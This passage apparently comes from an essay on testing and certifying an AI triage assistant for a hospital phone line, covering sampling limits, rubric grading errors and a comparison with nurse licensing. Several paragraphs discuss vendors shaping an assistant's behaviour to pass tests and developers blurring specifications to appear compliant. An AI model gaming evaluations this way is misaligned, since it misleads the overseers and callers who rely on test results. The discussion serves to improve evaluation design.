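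The result also doesn't cover new kinds of cases. Every sampling test has this limit, but it matters more here because hospitals use discretion partly to deal with situations nobody foresaw. A kind of call that makes up one in 1,000 distressed calls has a 69% chance of not appearing among 370 randomly drawn test calls. If a flood or a factory fire brings calls unlike any in the test, the pass provides hardly any evidence of how the assistant will handle them.

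The agreement rate also cannot justify an individual decision. Suppose a man asks why the assistant booked him an appointment instead of putting him through to a nurse, and the hospital replies that the assistant agrees with experts 85% of the time. That is a reason to have used the assistant, but it doesn't show that the decision on his call was reasonable, since his call may have been among the other 15%. An adequate answer would have to explain why a booking was reasonable given what he said.

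The most fundamental difficulty is that a failure rate combines all callers, while the hospital owes a duty of care to each one separately. Treating 99 callers well does not make up for neglecting another. A guarantee for each group of callers still combines the callers within that group. Frohnapfel and colleagues describe a similar tension in EU law, where a technical standard sorts products into compliant and non-compliant, while protecting fundamental rights usually means weighing the circumstances of the case.

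One could fairly object that no service can promise every caller the right outcome, and that a duty of care normally requires reasonable care, not perfection. A hospital that tested its assistant carefully has some evidence that it acted reasonably in opening the line. The hospital would still have to show that it acted reasonably towards the particular caller, for example by offering him a way to reach a nurse.

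### When the rubric replaces the judgement

Testers usually write a rubric so that they can score judgement and count the results, but graders may then apply the rubric's wording instead of its purpose. Ahmed and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's specification told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to do so with disclaimers and generic advice. When models gave CPR instructions in an emergency, the graders marked them as non-compliant, although the patient needed CPR. Training a model to score better on this item would have made the model worse.

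Rubrics can also lose the exceptions that make a rule sensible. Rhodes and Singer found that splitting a document into separate rules tended to drop the rules' qualifications, which made models appear to break the rules more often than they did. For the triage line, if "offer a nurse to a distressed caller, unless the caller has clearly declined" became "offer a nurse to a distressed caller", an assistant that respected a caller's refusal would fail.

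Guo and Wolfe wrote possible responses to each prompt, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared these labels with the verdicts under the rubric. The hospital could do the same, with nurses judging the whole call before they see the rubric. Calls where the two verdicts differ would show where the rubric needs changing. The hospital would have to finish these changes before the acceptance test.

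Even a good rubric gives providers a reason to prefer rigid rules, because predictable behaviour passes tests more easily. A vendor worried about requirement B could program the assistant to fetch a nurse at any mention of sadness. Outside assessors may add to this pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) lists "behavioral indeterminacy" as a shortcoming of Anthropic's approach, because the model decides how to balance competing principles. The criticism is fair if the aim is to know in advance what a model will do, but eliminating the indeterminacy would also eliminate the model's discretion.

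Chan points to a different risk, that developers under pressure to demonstrate adherence might make their specifications vaguer or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. The hospital can guard against this by writing requirement B itself. It can also discourage rigid rules by including calls where the obvious rule gives the wrong answer, such as one from a caller who cries with relief after good news and only wants to book a check-up.

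### The comparison with professional licensing

Many of these objections also apply to people. Examiners license nurses and doctors after seeing a sample of their work, and cannot watch them treat every kind of patient they will meet. Good performance on one case is a weak guide to performance on the next. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the error variance came from the individual test items. Patients still accept treatment from licensed professionals, and it would be unreasonable to reject an AI assistant merely because the evidence about it also comes from a sample.

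The evidence about the assistant could in one respect be much better than the evidence about a trainee nurse. An examiner might observe the nurse with a few dozen patients, but the outside body can give the assistant thousands of calls, repeat any of them and change one detail at a time. A nurse taking the same test would remember the earlier calls.

However, a licence is only part of the reason to trust a professional. A new nurse works under supervision, can ask a colleague for help and has to explain decisions when a patient complains. Courts can hold the nurse or the employer liable, and a regulator can withdraw the licence. Legal penalties cannot deter a language model, so they have to deter the vendor and the hospital instead.

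Examiners also rely on what people have in common. They don't test whether a trainee nurse understands that a flat voice can hide despair, because living among other people has usually taught her that. A model can pass the same exam and then make a mistake that no nurse would make, so the same score is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside the exam.

Scale weakens the comparison further. If one of the hospital's 50 nurses tends to book appointments for callers who should speak to someone at once, about 2% of such callers are at risk, and a colleague may notice. If the assistant has the same tendency, it affects every such caller at this hospital and at every other hospital that uses the same system. Buyl and colleagues similarly argue that judges' decisions build up slowly enough for others to review and correct them, whereas a model can repeat the same choice in millions of conversations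 at once. A fix can reach every hospital just as quickly, but only after someone notices the problem.

The hospital can replace most of the safeguards that come with a human licence. It could let callers ask for a nurse at any time, keep recordings so that a nurse can review disputed decisions, and accept legal responsibility for the assistant's choices as it would for an employee's. Since complaints are a poor guide to mistakes, nurses would also need to listen to a random sample of the assistant's calls every week, including calls that seemed to end well.
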